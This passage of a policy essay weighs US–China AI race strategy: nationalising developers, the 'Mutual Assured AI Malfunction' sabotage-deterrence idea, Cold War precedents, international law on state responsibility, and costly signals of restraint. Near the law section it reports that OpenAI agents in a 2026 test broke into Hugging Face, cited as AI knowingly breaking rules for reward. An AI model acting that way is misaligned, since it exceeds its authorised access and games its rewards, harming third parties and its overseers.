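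A larger American lead would give the United States time to slow down, but it would also give China a reason to act before that time ran out, which complicates the argument that a larger lead would be safer. Much would depend on whether Chinese leaders believed that the United States would use its lead to pause. They would be hard to persuade if the project were secret.

The argument that a single project would improve security is stronger, but it also has limits. A single project would have fewer computer networks to protect and more help from American intelligence agencies. But it would be a more valuable target, so China would probably try harder and sooner to break in. It might also grow so large that it had more employees and buildings to protect than the separate companies have. Forethought therefore thinks a merger might do more to stop weaker thieves than China. The government could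 also require strong security at several companies without merging them.

Tighter security would make some agreements easier to accept, because China would not want terrorists or a third country to steal American models. But the same measures could keep out the inspectors needed to verify compliance.

Outsiders would also lose some of the information they get from competition. When companies sell their best models, customers, rivals and foreign governments can test them. A single government project would have less reason to sell its strongest systems, and no American competitor would have the skill and motive to expose its false claims. The project's close links with the military would also make it look more like a weapons programme, even if much of its work were civilian.

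Forethought tentatively concludes that a merger would do more harm than good, mainly because of what it could do to power within the United States. A small group in charge of the only advanced project could ignore the checks meant to restrain it, and might even seize the government. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* considers whether the first successful project could become a world government in practice. If that seemed likely, foreign governments would have as much to fear from it as Americans would.

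The design of the project could reduce some of these problems. A government project might do only the initial training and safety tests, and be required to share models nearly as good as its best with several companies, which would adapt and sell them. Forethought also suggests keeping several developers but requiring a central body to approve the training of significantly more capable AI. This would be close to a licensing law, and would give the government one of the main powers it needs for a treaty without merging the developers.

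### When it helps to know a rival's strength

A secret national project would make American progress harder for China to judge. This could make the race either safer or more dangerous, according to a formal model in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024). In the model, states race to use a powerful technology that could cause a disaster for everyone, and each can improve its chance of winning by taking less care.

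If the states learn that one is far ahead, they compete less. The leader can be careful and still expect to win, and the state behind gains little by taking more risks. But if they learn they are nearly level, both have reason to cut back on safety to win. On balance, public knowledge of both sides' capabilities makes the race safer than private knowledge does, except when a small lead is very likely to decide the winner.

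An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose two rivals are equally likely to be close together or far apart, and the chance of disaster is 10 per cent when neither knows the other's strength. If they learn each other's strength, the chance falls to 2 per cent when they are far apart and rises to 14 per cent when they are close. The average is 8 per cent, so the information makes disaster less likely. Now suppose a slight lead almost guarantees victory. Rivals who learn they are close might then take such extreme risks that their chance of disaster rises to 40 per cent, which raises the average to 21 per cent. Hiding their capabilities would be safer if it kept the chance below 21 per cent.

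"The Manhattan Trap" and Aschenbrenner's case for the Project both assume this second kind of race. Sharing information about capabilities could therefore do harm unless the two governments had agreed to stop racing. But evidence that one side has stopped training new models can reassure the other without revealing who is ahead.

Emery-Xu and colleagues study states that take too little care in developing a technology, not states that attack each other. In their model, a country that learns it is far behind may behave more safely, but in the Manhattan Trap that country also has the strongest motive for a preventive attack. Better information about who is ahead could therefore make an AI accident less likely but war more likely.

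### A national race or a negotiated deal

The AI Futures Project, a research group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, compares a government-backed race with an agreement between the United States and China to slow down. In *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, a guest post on the group's blog, Marsh calls the agreement Plan A and the race Plan B.

Under Plan B, the US government would try to build a lead of at least a year, then use that time to research, with AI's help, how to keep more powerful AI under control. It would work with willing developers and sabotage others, including Chinese ones. SmarterX reports that in *AI 2040*, the group's July 2026 scenario, Plan B now means confronting China with a US-led coalition, and using up the American lead to work on safety is now Plan C.

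Marsh prefers a deal because it is unclear how a national race would end. The United States might gain a decisive advantage and impose its will on China, or hand control to AI systems that it could not fully trust. China might see either outcome coming and escalate, possibly to a world war. The two countries could also make a deal later, but it would be harder to verify because both would have produced many more chips by then.

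Marsh still thinks Plan B would be better than leaving the race to private companies, because at least one of them would probably rush ahead with an unsafe system. The post also argues that war with China might not be much less likely under private development. If so, China would be responding mainly to how close the United States seemed to superintelligence, and a merger would matter mostly by changing that impression.

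A national project might also be useful as a threat in negotiations. If the United States became better at racing, China would have more reason to accept a deal, but the United States would have less reason to offer one. Suppose the two countries can share benefits worth 100 by agreeing, while a race would leave the United States with 35 and China with 25. Both would then accept any deal that gave the United States between 35 and 75. If a national project shifted 15 of the benefits of a race from China to the United States, that range would become 50 to 90. The United States could demand better terms, but the range of deals acceptable to both would be just as wide.

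The range of agreements both countries would accept would shrink if a national project reduced their combined losses from the race. Safer development could make an agreement less likely, because both sides would have less to lose without one. Marsh is wary of measures that improve the American position in a race, both for this reason and because China might see them as preparation for a confrontation.

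The comparison also has to allow for deals that fail. Friedman points out in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the scenario's own analysis gives the agreement about a 48 per cent chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years. Plan A could still be the better choice, but a failed agreement might leave the two countries racing again with more computing power than before.

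In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo suggests that the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to do the same. He does not think a deal has to begin with a national project. A reader commenting on AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* argued that private ownership and a deal with China could not coexist, because a government that took superintelligence seriously would never leave it to companies. That may be a good prediction about politics, but a government could keep its side of a pause by refusing to license new training runs, whoever owned the developers.

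## Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI project

A government that fears a rival's AI project can threaten to sabotage or attack it. The United States and the Soviet Union both considered attacking China's nuclear weapons programme in the 1960s, but neither did. "Superintelligence Strategy", a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that the AI powers already face similar threats from one another, and that these threats could stop any of them from seeking superintelligence alone.

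### Why the United States left China's bomb programme alone

The Joint Chiefs of Staff warned in 1961 that a Chinese nuclear bomb would weaken the American position in Asia. In January 1963 President Kennedy's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, told the head of the CIA that the president would find such a weapon intolerable. The historians William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson reconstructed the discussions from declassified files in 2000. They describe a 1963 list of options that ranged from a naval blockade and commando raids to conventional bombing and a nuclear strike.

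In July 1963 Kennedy told Averell Harriman, who was in Moscow to negotiate a ban on most nuclear tests, to find out whether Khrushchev would act against China's nuclear programme or accept American action against it. Khrushchev showed no interest. That September Kennedy asked Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of Taiwan's leader, about landing a few hundred commandos near the Chinese nuclear plants, but Kennedy was wary of repeating the failed 1961 invasion of Cuba.

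In April 1964 Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, argued against attacking China's nuclear plants. He expected a small Chinese arsenal to change little, because China could not use it without provoking devastating American retaliation. Bombing the plants would probably delay the programme by only a few years, and Washington could not be sure that it had found them all. An attack would also make the United States look like the aggressor.

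President Johnson's senior advisers decided in September 1964 that they would rather let China test a bomb than attack without provocation. Bundy then approached Moscow once more, but the Soviet ambassador took a Chinese bomb for granted and played down its importance. Johnson was also campaigning for election as the safer choice on war and peace.

American intelligence was as unreliable as the planner had feared. Analysts expected China to use plutonium and thought a test before the end of 1964 was unlikely, but China exploded a uranium bomb on 16 October that year.

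### The Soviet threats of 1969

By 1969 China had tested a hydrogen bomb but had few means of delivering one to Moscow. That March Chinese troops ambushed Soviet border guards on Zhenbao, a disputed island in the Ussuri River. Over the summer Soviet officials began to hint at a nuclear attack. On 18 August a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked a State Department official over lunch how the United States would react if the Soviet Union destroyed China's nuclear plants. The head of the CIA then told reporters that Moscow had been sounding out its allies about a strike.

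Michael Gerson, who studied the crisis for the American research institute CNA in 2010, found that Chinese leaders paid little attention to the Soviet hints until this news came from Washington. They then took the danger so seriously that they left Beijing in October and put their forces on alert.

Most of the Soviet records are still closed, so it is unclear whether the threat was a bluff. A strike could have missed some of China's weapons and started a long war with a country of about 800 million people. The Nixon administration had also made clear that it did not want China crushed. Moscow got part of what it wanted without attacking, since China agreed to border talks that autumn. But China kept its weapons and soon sought better relations with the United States.

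China's government ran the whole programme in both cases, so ownership did not vary. Each time, the stronger country could tolerate a small Chinese arsenal. In Powell's terms, the expected shift in power was too small to make war worthwhile. A state that expected a rival's AI to bring permanent dominance would have much more reason to attack, but today that rival could retaliate with a large nuclear force.

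### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In 2025, Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposed a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. They expect a state to fear a rival's superintelligence because it could give the rival overwhelming power if controlled and endanger everyone if not. The threatened state would therefore disable the project before it succeeded. If every state expected this, none would gain by openly bidding for dominance.

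A threat of sabotage can deter a state from starting an AI project even if the sabotage is not certain to succeed. Suppose a project costs 20, has an even chance of success, and would be worth 100 if it succeeded. Without interference, its expected value is 0.5 × 100 − 20 = 30. If rivals have a 70 per cent chance of disabling it first, that falls to 0.5 × 0.3 × 100 − 20 = −5, and the state does better not to start. The project is worth starting only if the chance of sabotage is below 60 per cent.

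This simple calculation leaves out that a state also races because it fears losing. But under MAIM, its rival faces the same threat of sabotage. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) notes that mutual deterrence slows both sides down, whereas a race speeds both up.

A state making this threat would begin by spying on the rival's project, then move to covert sabotage, then to open cyberattacks, and would physically attack data centres only as a last resort. Each step gives the other government a chance to stop or negotiate. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that a regime of this kind may arise by default, though its stability is very uncertain. With close enough monitoring, it could come to resemble an agreement under which each side can halt the other's dangerous projects.

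MAIM can deter only if states can see how far a rival's project has progressed and share some idea of what would provoke an attack. They also need a way to disable the project and some confidence that the rival's retaliation would stay limited.

### Seeing the danger in time

Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, expects Chinese intelligence to follow American AI development closely, because American developers are unlikely to have good enough security to keep spies out. But spies can report what a model does today more easily than how its successor will affect the balance of power. Delaney also notes that many influential people in China doubt that today's kind of AI will lead to superintelligence. If they are wrong, China could learn of the danger too late.

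MAIM also depends on the speed of progress, and works best if AI takes months or a few years to improve itself from roughly human ability to superintelligence. If this took only days, a rival might not notice in time, while over decades the rival could catch up and would have nothing to prevent.

Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, doubts that intelligence about a rival's AI could ever be good enough to justify starting a war. The American experience with China's first nuclear bomb supports his doubt. Analysts had large, distinctive plants to photograph but still got the timing and type of bomb wrong.

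Even with good intelligence, a state would need to know when to act. A nuclear launch is a distinct event, but AI progress has no obvious equivalent. The usual candidate is the point when AI systems take over AI research and start to accelerate it. Delaney points out that this too would happen gradually. A government could add computing power and enlarge its training runs a little at a time, so that no single step would seem to justify an attack.

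Delaney sets out two replies available to defenders of MAIM. The first is that vague threats can still deter. Russia does not know exactly which incursion would lead a NATO country to shoot down one of its aircraft, but it would probably be bolder if it knew that none would. The second is that a state can reveal its limits gradually, because small acts of sabotage would warn the rival before larger ones followed.

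The comparison with aircraft is weak because a Russian pilot and a NATO commander can both see where the border is, while an AI developer might not know that its latest model had crossed a limit that Chinese officials had never disclosed. Covert sabotage is also a poor warning if the victim mistakes it for a technical fault.

In his contribution to *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage distinguishes a coalition that threatens force if a rival breaches a defined safety standard from a state that strikes because no standard exists. In the first case the rival knows how to avoid an attack, so agreed limits would help. But two states that had negotiated such a standard and could check compliance would already have most of an arms control treaty.

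The United States has not settled its red lines for attacks on American AI. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) calls this a significant gap. It recommends a detailed secret policy on responding to theft or sabotage, and a shorter, deliberately less specific public statement. If China were equally vague about what AI development it would tolerate, neither government would know which of its own actions might start a conflict.

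### Disabling a project without starting a war

Mazarr and two RAND colleagues argue that the threat behind MAIM is not credible, because neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Delaney replies that advanced computing is concentrated in relatively few places and is easy to disrupt. Part of the disagreement is over what sabotage has to achieve. Destroying a country's whole AI industry would take a major war, but Delaney counts sabotage as effective if it delays development by six months.

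Past sabotage has usually caused delays, but with drawbacks. The Stuxnet computer worm, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, wrecked about a thousand Iranian centrifuges around 2010, and Iran replaced them. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, after which Iraq expanded its secret weapons programme. A delay in AI might still help if it let a rival catch up or gave diplomats time to negotiate, but the victim would also learn to hide and protect its next project.

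Better security for AI projects could make MAIM more dangerous. *Against racing to AGI* warns that if AI projects became very hard to sabotage by cyberattack or other covert means, deterrence would depend on the threat of missile strikes. A state without milder options would have to choose between doing nothing and starting a war. Delaney concludes that someone who wants MAIM to work should oppose the strongest security for AI developers and favour building data centres in remote places, where an attack would kill fewer people. This is in tension with Hendrycks and his co-authors' aim of keeping powerful AI away from terrorists, because if Chinese intelligence can break into a network, other thieves may be able to as well.

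Several writers in 2026 preferred to protect AI projects against attack. Mazarr wants both governments to promise not to attack each other's AI, and to disperse and protect their own systems so that neither could gain by breaking the promise. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also recommend making the AI industry more resilient, and building defences against an enemy's new AI-enabled weapons. Their strategy does not aim to win or slow the AI race.

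Mazarr argues that MAIM misunderstands the nuclear deterrence it is named after. Deterrence held during the Cold War because neither side could strike first and escape retaliation, whereas MAIM would keep both sides permanently ready to strike first. The RAND critics feared "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror" in which each government watched the other obsessively and might misread what it saw. They also noted that a state that reached superintelligence before being attacked might be able to block any later attack, which would give its rival a reason to strike early.

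The case for resilience depends heavily on Mazarr's expectation that superintelligence will arrive gradually and unevenly, with no single moment when one country could dominate the rest. If progress came in a sudden leap, a well-protected project would frighten rivals more than an exposed one.

Retaliation is the hardest condition to assess. Ferguson recalls that Henry Kissinger identified a similar problem in 1957, when American strategy relied on the threat of all-out nuclear war, and that the United States later moved to "flexible response", a range of smaller options that it could more believably use. MAIM's escalation ladder has the same purpose. But AI data centres also serve banks, hospitals and armed forces, so the victim might see a limited attack on an AI project as the start of a wider attack.

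Secrecy can limit retaliation, since a government that is unsure who sabotaged its data centre may hesitate to hit back. That hesitation also makes sabotage safer for the attacker. In the RAND volume, Karl Mueller observes that covert attacks undermine any deterrent based on punishment, because the victim has to identify the attacker before punishing it.

### Whether AI could overturn nuclear deterrence

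The strongest motive for a preventive attack would disappear if AI could not give anyone a decisive advantage. Nuclear deterrence is the main reason to think it could not.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses a simple model to show how deterrence works. In the model, winning is worth V, a failed first strike brings retaliation that does damage D, launching the strike costs I, and the strike succeeds with probability π. Striking is worthwhile only if V exceeds (I + (1 − π)D)/π. With D at 1,000 and I at 10, a strike that is 90 per cent likely to succeed is worthwhile if victory is worth more than about 122. If the victim can probably hit back, and the chance of success is only 10 per cent, victory must be worth more than 9,100, so attacking is rarely worthwhile.

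The paper argues that the loser of a race to AGI would be unable to retaliate, because it assumes that the winner would dominate in every field. On that assumption, a state would gain no safety by waiting.

Fearon disputes that assumption in his essay for Kreps and colleagues. To escape nuclear retaliation, a country with superintelligence would have to destroy all of its enemy's weapons at once or stop every one the enemy launched. Either would require thousands of steps to go right the first time, because nobody could rehearse them. The defender could also respond cheaply by building decoys, moving its weapons at random, disconnecting its command systems from outside networks, or keeping missile submarines in inland lakes where enemy ships cannot follow.

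North Korea's economy is tiny compared with that of the United States, but its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade. Fearon expects any nuclear state to remain that dangerous to invade even if its rival has better AI. If so, China would have little reason to risk war over an American project, and the United States would have little reason to race for a decisive military advantage.

Fearon's argument is convincing about invasion but less reassuring about other ways to bring down a government. He thinks AI could help people spread distrust and weaken a country from within, although he worries more about terrorists and small groups than about great powers. Chinese leaders might fear an American campaign to turn their population against them, and submarines would not protect them from that.

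Leaders could also act on a false belief. Mueller separates what AI can do from what governments believe it can do, and warns that these beliefs may drive their decisions. A leader who wrongly believed that a rival was about to neutralise their own country's nuclear weapons might attack for the same reasons as one who was right.

### Estimates of the risk

Burdette and Demelash (2025) examined three scenarios in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* and judged that the probability of war was low in absolute terms. They thought a state was more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. A later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reaches the same conclusion.

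Burdette and Demelash's finding suggests a danger that the leader will attack the state that is behind, whereas MAIM's defenders mostly imagine the reverse. A plausible explanation is that the leader would have seen what AGI can do and might expect to win, while the state behind would have to attack a stronger enemy on the basis of a forecast. The American discussions of 1961–64 fit this pattern, since the country with the larger arsenal was considering an attack on a newcomer.

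According to the study, as summarised in the newsletter Import AI, leaders would weigh four things: the size and speed of the expected shift in power, how well an attack would work, what the attacker would lose by it, and whether they expected conflict anyway. The risk is highest when leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and a lasting military lead to whoever gets it first. The newsletter notes that teaching politicians how powerful AI may become could therefore make them more willing to attack.

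*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* gives two reasons to expect restraint. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and they would find it hard to justify war over a rival's apparently harmless computing. But it suggests they might risk war if they could see a rival's AI rapidly improving itself. Kennedy accepted some danger of nuclear war in 1962 to get Soviet missiles out of Cuba.

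Delaney puts numbers on MAIM, using the case of China responding to an American lead:

| Step in the argument | Delaney's probability |
|---|---|
| China expects American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless | 70% |
| If so, China sabotages American AI enough to delay it by at least six months | 60% |
| If so, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war | 60% |
| All three | About 25% |

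The same figures also imply a chance of about 17 per cent (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4) that China carries out serious sabotage and the United States does not back down. That outcome need not be a nuclear war, and Delaney offers the figures as personal judgements. On these estimates, though, for every three cases in which the threat works, there are about two in which it leads to a confrontation that neither side has stopped.

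Patell and Guest place Hendrycks and his co-authors at the high end of opinion on how likely preventive conflict is, and Burdette's group at the low end. The two views are closer when cyber sabotage is considered separately from war. States have sabotaged one another's weapons programmes many times without going to war, so covert attacks on AI projects could be frequent even if the risk of open fighting is low.

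The disagreement is also partly about trust. In their reply to critics, Hendrycks and Adam Khoja argue that states cannot trust a rival not to use superintelligence against them. Patell and Guest object that they ignore the possibility of deliberately building such trust. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) models the race as a series of games. The final game adds dangers that build up over time, such as misuse or AI systems that pursue the wrong goals. These dangers could lead the players to cooperate in keeping powerful AI from spreading.

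### When an AI attack counts as an act of state

State ownership could change how a government interprets an attack on an AI project. International law partly addresses this through rules on state responsibility, which the UN's International Law Commission completed in 2001. Courts treat most of these rules as binding on all states.

| Who carries out the attack | Is that country's government responsible? |
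|---|---|
| An army or spy agency, using AI that anyone may have built | Yes |
| A company using public powers that the law has given it | Yes |
| A private company acting on the government's instructions, or under its control during the attack | Yes |
| A state-owned company acting on its own | Ownership alone is not enough |
| A private company acting on its own | Normally no, unless the government adopts the attack as its own |

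Ownership therefore matters less in law than one might expect. The Commission's commentary treats a state-owned company as separate from the state unless the company exercises public powers or the government uses its control to make the company carry out the act in question. When the NSA uses Anthropic's Mythos model against Chinese networks, as it reportedly has, the United States is responsible even though a private company built the model. The International Court of Justice held in its 1986 Nicaragua judgment that funding and training rebels did not make the United States responsible for everything they did, because responsibility required effective control over the particular operations.

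A government can still break international law by failing to act. The same court ruled in 1949 that a state must not knowingly let others use its territory to violate another country's rights. If Washington knew that an American company's AI was attacking Chinese hospitals and did nothing, it could not excuse itself on the grounds that the company was privately owned.

Full state ownership, in which the government also decides how the system is used, would usually put the developer's work in the first or third row. It would also make accidents more dangerous. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites an investigation of the incident by the evaluation group METR as evidence that AI systems knowingly break rules to get rewards.

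If such agents had broken into a Chinese military laboratory during a private developer's test, Washington could have denied ordering the attack, helped to investigate and punished the company. This would have been much harder if a government agency had been running the test, because a state is responsible for its officials even when they exceed their orders. The law is not yet settled on AI systems that exceed their orders, but a court would probably treat such a system as the agency's equipment.

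These rules assign responsibility only once investigators know who acted. Evidence that an attacker used an American model would not prove that the attacker was American, since criminals or another government could have rented or stolen the model. When a private developer has millions of customers, its government can plausibly say that someone else used the model. If a model existed only inside a government facility, China would have far more reason to blame Washington for anything the model did.

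Who owns the target matters less in law. Bombing a data centre in Virginia would be a use of force against the United States even if a private company owned every server. Preventive force would almost certainly be illegal whoever owned the target, because the UN Charter allows self-defence against an armed attack, and training an AI model is not one. The Security Council unanimously condemned Israel's preventive raid on Iraq's Osirak nuclear reactor in 1981.

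Ownership matters more in cyber operations that cause no physical damage. Many international lawyers think that such an operation violates a country's sovereignty if it interferes with the government's own functions, and a state AI laboratory's work could qualify as a government function more easily than a company's. In wartime, however, a data centre that the armed forces use could become a lawful target, whoever owns it.

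Governments do not always react more strongly to attacks on state property than to attacks on private companies. The United States imposed sanctions on North Korea in 2015 after blaming it for a cyberattack on Sony Pictures, a private film company. Iran did not go to war over Stuxnet, although the worm had damaged a state nuclear plant.

### What state ownership does to the decision to attack

Nationalising an AI developer would make an attack on it a more direct challenge to the government, which should help to deter attacks. Nationalisation might also persuade a rival that the project was a weapon. Suppose Chinese leaders expect to lose 100 if an American project leads to American dominance, and an attack would prevent this half the time. If the project is private and they expect to lose 15 from retaliation, an attack is worthwhile once they think the chance of American dominance is above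 15/(0.5 × 100), or 30 per cent.

If state ownership raises the harm from retaliation to 25, and better security cuts the attack's chance of success to 40 per cent, the threshold rises to 25/(0.4 × 100), or 62.5 per cent. Leaders who put the danger at 40 per cent would have attacked the private project but would not attack the state one.

But nationalisation could also change their estimate of the danger. They would still hold back if it rose from 20 to 50 per cent, but at 70 per cent they would attack a project that they would have tolerated in private hands. Patell and Guest's evidence that Chinese military writers already treat American companies as part of American power suggests that nationalisation would raise the estimate only slightly. A secret crash programme with dominance as its stated aim would suggest a much larger increase.

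The calculation also depends on the United States retaliating less for an attack on a private company than for one on a state project. The Sony case suggests this may be wrong. Washington could also remove the difference by promising in advance to defend private developers, and *AI Security Priorities* proposes commitments that cover theft and sabotage across the American AI industry. With such a promise in place, nationalisation would add little to deterrence but could still make the project look more threatening.

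State ownership would probably also change the form of an attack. A government facility with tight security would be harder to spy on or sabotage quietly. That might rule out the early steps of MAIM's escalation ladder and leave China with only more violent ways of stopping the project. A private company with military-grade protection would have the same effect.

A threat of sabotage works only if someone on the threatened side can comply with it. Delaney treats the United States as a single decision-maker but acknowledges that private companies now make many of the key choices about AI. If China sabotaged one developer, the others might carry on, and the president might have no clear legal power to stop them. A government that owned the developers, or had the power to refuse them training licences, could order all of them to halt and offer the halt in exchange for a Chinese one.

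## How a state with decisive AI could reassure its rivals

A threat to sabotage a rival's AI project works only if the rival believes that stopping will keep it safe. RUSI's *Reassurance in the Age of AI* cites Schelling's observation that "One more step and I shoot" deters only alongside a promise not to shoot someone who stops. The state in the lead also has to reassure its rival. If Chinese leaders expect the United States to destroy their government once American AI is strong enough, they may think they have little to lose by attacking first.

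Patell and Guest look for ways to make the promise believable. Under the strategy they call restraint, the United States would choose not to threaten its rivals' survival even if its AI made that possible. It could still use AI to grow richer and lead the world in innovation. They defend restraint as self-interest, since a war with China would badly harm the United States even if it won. During the Cold War, American governments sometimes arranged their nuclear forces to keep the peace, even though this somewhat reduced their chances of winning a war.

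### Why a promise made today may not last

The power shift problem is that a penalty large enough to hold a state back today may look small once AI has made that state much stronger. In the model in Patell and Guest's appendix, the United States promises restraint and accepts a penalty for breaking that promise. China then decides whether to attack. If China does not attack, the United States gains a decisive advantage and decides whether to use it. An aggressive American government will keep the promise only if the penalty is at least as large as the value it puts on dominating China.

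Suppose, using invented numbers, that the penalty for breaking the promise is 100 and dominance is worth 60 to the United States. Breaking the promise would leave the United States 40 worse off, so even an aggressive government keeps it. If AI raises the value of dominance to 600, breaking the promise brings a net gain of 500. Chinese leaders can foresee this. If they would lose 200 from being dominated and 20 from a preventive war, they attack while they still can, even though the penalty is large enough to deter the United States today.

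The penalty may also matter less over time. Losing $500 billion would hurt the United States now, but it might mean little if AI had made the US economy several times larger.

The type shift problem is that leaders and their aims change. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missile defences, so that each stayed exposed to the other's retaliation. The treaty lasted three decades, until President George W. Bush withdrew the United States from it in 2002. A decisive advantage might also change the people who held it. No official has ever had that much power, so a rival may assume the worst.

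In the model, China refrains from attacking only if the chance that a restrained government turns aggressive is no higher than China's loss from war divided by its loss from being dominated. With the figures above, that threshold is 20/200, or 10 per cent. Suppose each presidential term brings a 5 per cent chance of a lasting turn to aggression. If Chinese leaders expect decisive AI after two terms, the risk is just under 10 per cent and they wait. If they expect it after three, the risk is about 14 per cent and they attack, even if they trust the current president completely.

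### Signals that cost something

Since anyone can make a promise, political scientists look for costly signals, actions whose price reveals a state's intentions or changes its incentives. Patell and Guest consider four kinds:

| Signal | When the state pays | Example | Could it hold back an aggressive state? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Only if it breaks the promise | A public pledge that voters and allies would punish it for breaking | Yes, if the penalty is at least as large as the prize |
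| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | Money spent on making AI systems respect other countries' sovereignty | No |
| Instalment cost | Later, whatever it does | Further years of funding for that research | No |
| Reducible cost | Now, with a refund for keeping the promise | Assets deposited with a third party | Yes, if the deposit is at least as large as the prize |

Sunk costs do not reassure rivals because an aggressive state has more reason to accept them than a restrained one. Suppose a preventive war would mean a loss of 50 for the United States, and dominance is worth 600 to an aggressive government. A restrained government would accept sunk costs of up to 50 to avoid the war, while an aggressive one would accept up to 650, because peace would also let it achieve dominance later. Any sunk cost large enough to deter the aggressive government would therefore already be too large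 for the restrained one.

Tying hands instead works by penalizing a government for breaking its promise. If the penalty is large enough, both kinds of government make the promise and keep it, so China can rely on it even though it learns nothing about American intentions.

A penalty of that size is hard to find. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to China if the United States seemed to gain from it. Other governments usually punish a broken promise by refusing to cooperate later, but a dominant state might not need their cooperation. Patell and Guest think the remaining penalty, ruling as a hated tyrant instead of leading a prosperous world, is real but probably too small.

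A record of restraint would help reassure rivals, but the United States has not built one recently. CSIS's *AI and Grand Strategy* describes a series of overseas raids and threats of land grabs in the first year of Trump's second term. In March 2026 a reporter asked China's defence ministry about the American military's reported use of AI in operations against Venezuela and Iran. According to Xinhua's *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026), the spokesman opposed using a lead in AI to seek "absolute military dominance" or to undermine other countries' sovereignty. Patell and Guest want Washington to make a similar promise, although Beijing would ask for one whether or not it intended to believe it.

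### Removing the option to attack

A foreclosure guarantee would make it very difficult or impossible for the United States to threaten a rival's survival, whatever a later government wanted. It would therefore address both the power shift and the type shift. To provide such a guarantee, developers could build AI systems that lack the most dangerous abilities, such as designing new weapons or carrying out devastating cyberattacks. Or they could build systems that have these abilities but refuse to use them against another state, even on the government's orders.

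Nobody yet knows how to make an AI system reliably refuse prohibited tasks, and anyone who holds the model's weights can cheaply undo much of its safety training. A system with no obvious military abilities could still do research that leads to new weapons, and a ban broad enough to prevent this would also block much useful science.

An obedient system might also help build an unrestricted successor. Patell and Guest consider requiring each system to pass the same limits on to the next. But AI safety researchers generally want to be able to correct a system's goals, and this rule would deliberately make correction harder. Somebody could use the same method to make bad principles permanent. Rivals would also need proof that every known system followed the rule and that no secret systems existed, and no current verification method could provide it.

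### Measures the United States could start now

Patell and Guest suggest combining several weaker measures. Diplomacy is the easiest of these. Private assurances prove little, but regular meetings let Chinese officials check whether American aims have changed with the people in office, and let American officials learn whether China believes them. Diplomats can also point to benefits both countries would share, such as cures for diseases.

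The United States has already promised to respect other countries' sovereignty, in the UN Charter and in the 1972 Shanghai Communiqué with China. Developers could write the same principle into their model specifications, the documents that set out how an AI system should behave. Government rules could then require an audit whenever someone removed this limit, allow only a few people to use the unrestricted version, and require publication of any change to the specification. An aggressive government could still get around these safeguards, but doing so would take longer and more people would notice.

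The Pentagon's 2026 demand that AI companies accept "any lawful use" works against this idea, because under such a contract a company's own specification can't rule out anything the law allows. But if Congress made it illegal to use AI to attack another state's survival, the same contract wording would exclude such attacks.

The president could also appoint officials with a record of caring about sovereignty, especially to oversee secret weapons. This is a weak signal by itself, since those officials built their records in ordinary conditions and a later president could replace them.

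New weapons from AI research would probably fall under special access programmes, the Pentagon's strictest secrecy rules. The Secretary of War can currently waive normal reporting on such a programme, so that only a handful of people in Congress learn of it. Patell and Guest suggest ending these waivers for AI-derived weapons and declaring that the United States would use the weapons only in response to aggression. But announcing rules for such weapons might convince China that they were coming.

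Congress could also require its approval before a first strike, meaning an attack designed to leave the victim unable to hit back. The Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war, but presidents have often used force without its approval. The Obama administration argued that its 2011 air strikes on Libya did not count as "hostilities" under the War Powers Resolution, which normally requires a president to end hostilities within 60 days unless Congress authorizes them. The Trump administration claimed it did not need congressional approval to bomb Syria in 2018 or Iran's nuclear sites in 2025.

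A new law would need careful drafting to cover AI-enabled attacks. A 2014 bill required consultation before combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, but an AI-enabled attack might involve no soldiers and be over in an hour. The president can also order a covert operation and tell only eight congressional leaders, or in some cases tell nobody until afterwards. Patell and Guest would narrow these exceptions, because a secret attack is an obvious way to use a decisive advantage.

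### Escrow, shields and automatic penalties

If these measures were too weak, the United States could hand over something valuable as a deposit. Returning it on a fixed date would be unsafe, because the United States might attack once it had the deposit back. Patell and Guest therefore suggest using AI chips housed in a country that Washington does not control. American companies could use the chips remotely as long as the United States kept its promise, and the host could seize or destroy them if it did not.

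The deposit would have to be enormous, and it might need to grow with the American economy. A state with decisive AI might also try to take the deposit back by force. But the state would have to strike the host and its main target at the same time, which is harder than striking one.

Active shields are weapons with locks that let them fire only after an enemy has attacked. They would reassure China only if they made up most of the American arsenal and China could confirm that nobody had removed the locks. Both sides would also have reason to deceive the sensors that detect an attack, since the United States could fake one to unlock its weapons and China could hide a real one to keep them locked. A simpler lock that stops a missile from working inside Chinese airspace would be harder to fool, because it depends only on the missile's location.

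The last proposal is an automatic penalty, such as a switch that cuts power to important military data centres if the United States strikes first. Even an automatic penalty may need other governments to enforce it. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, for example, had a rule that if a participant reported a serious violation, UN sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Britain, France and Germany used the rule in 2025, but Russia and China refused to recognise the renewed sanctions.

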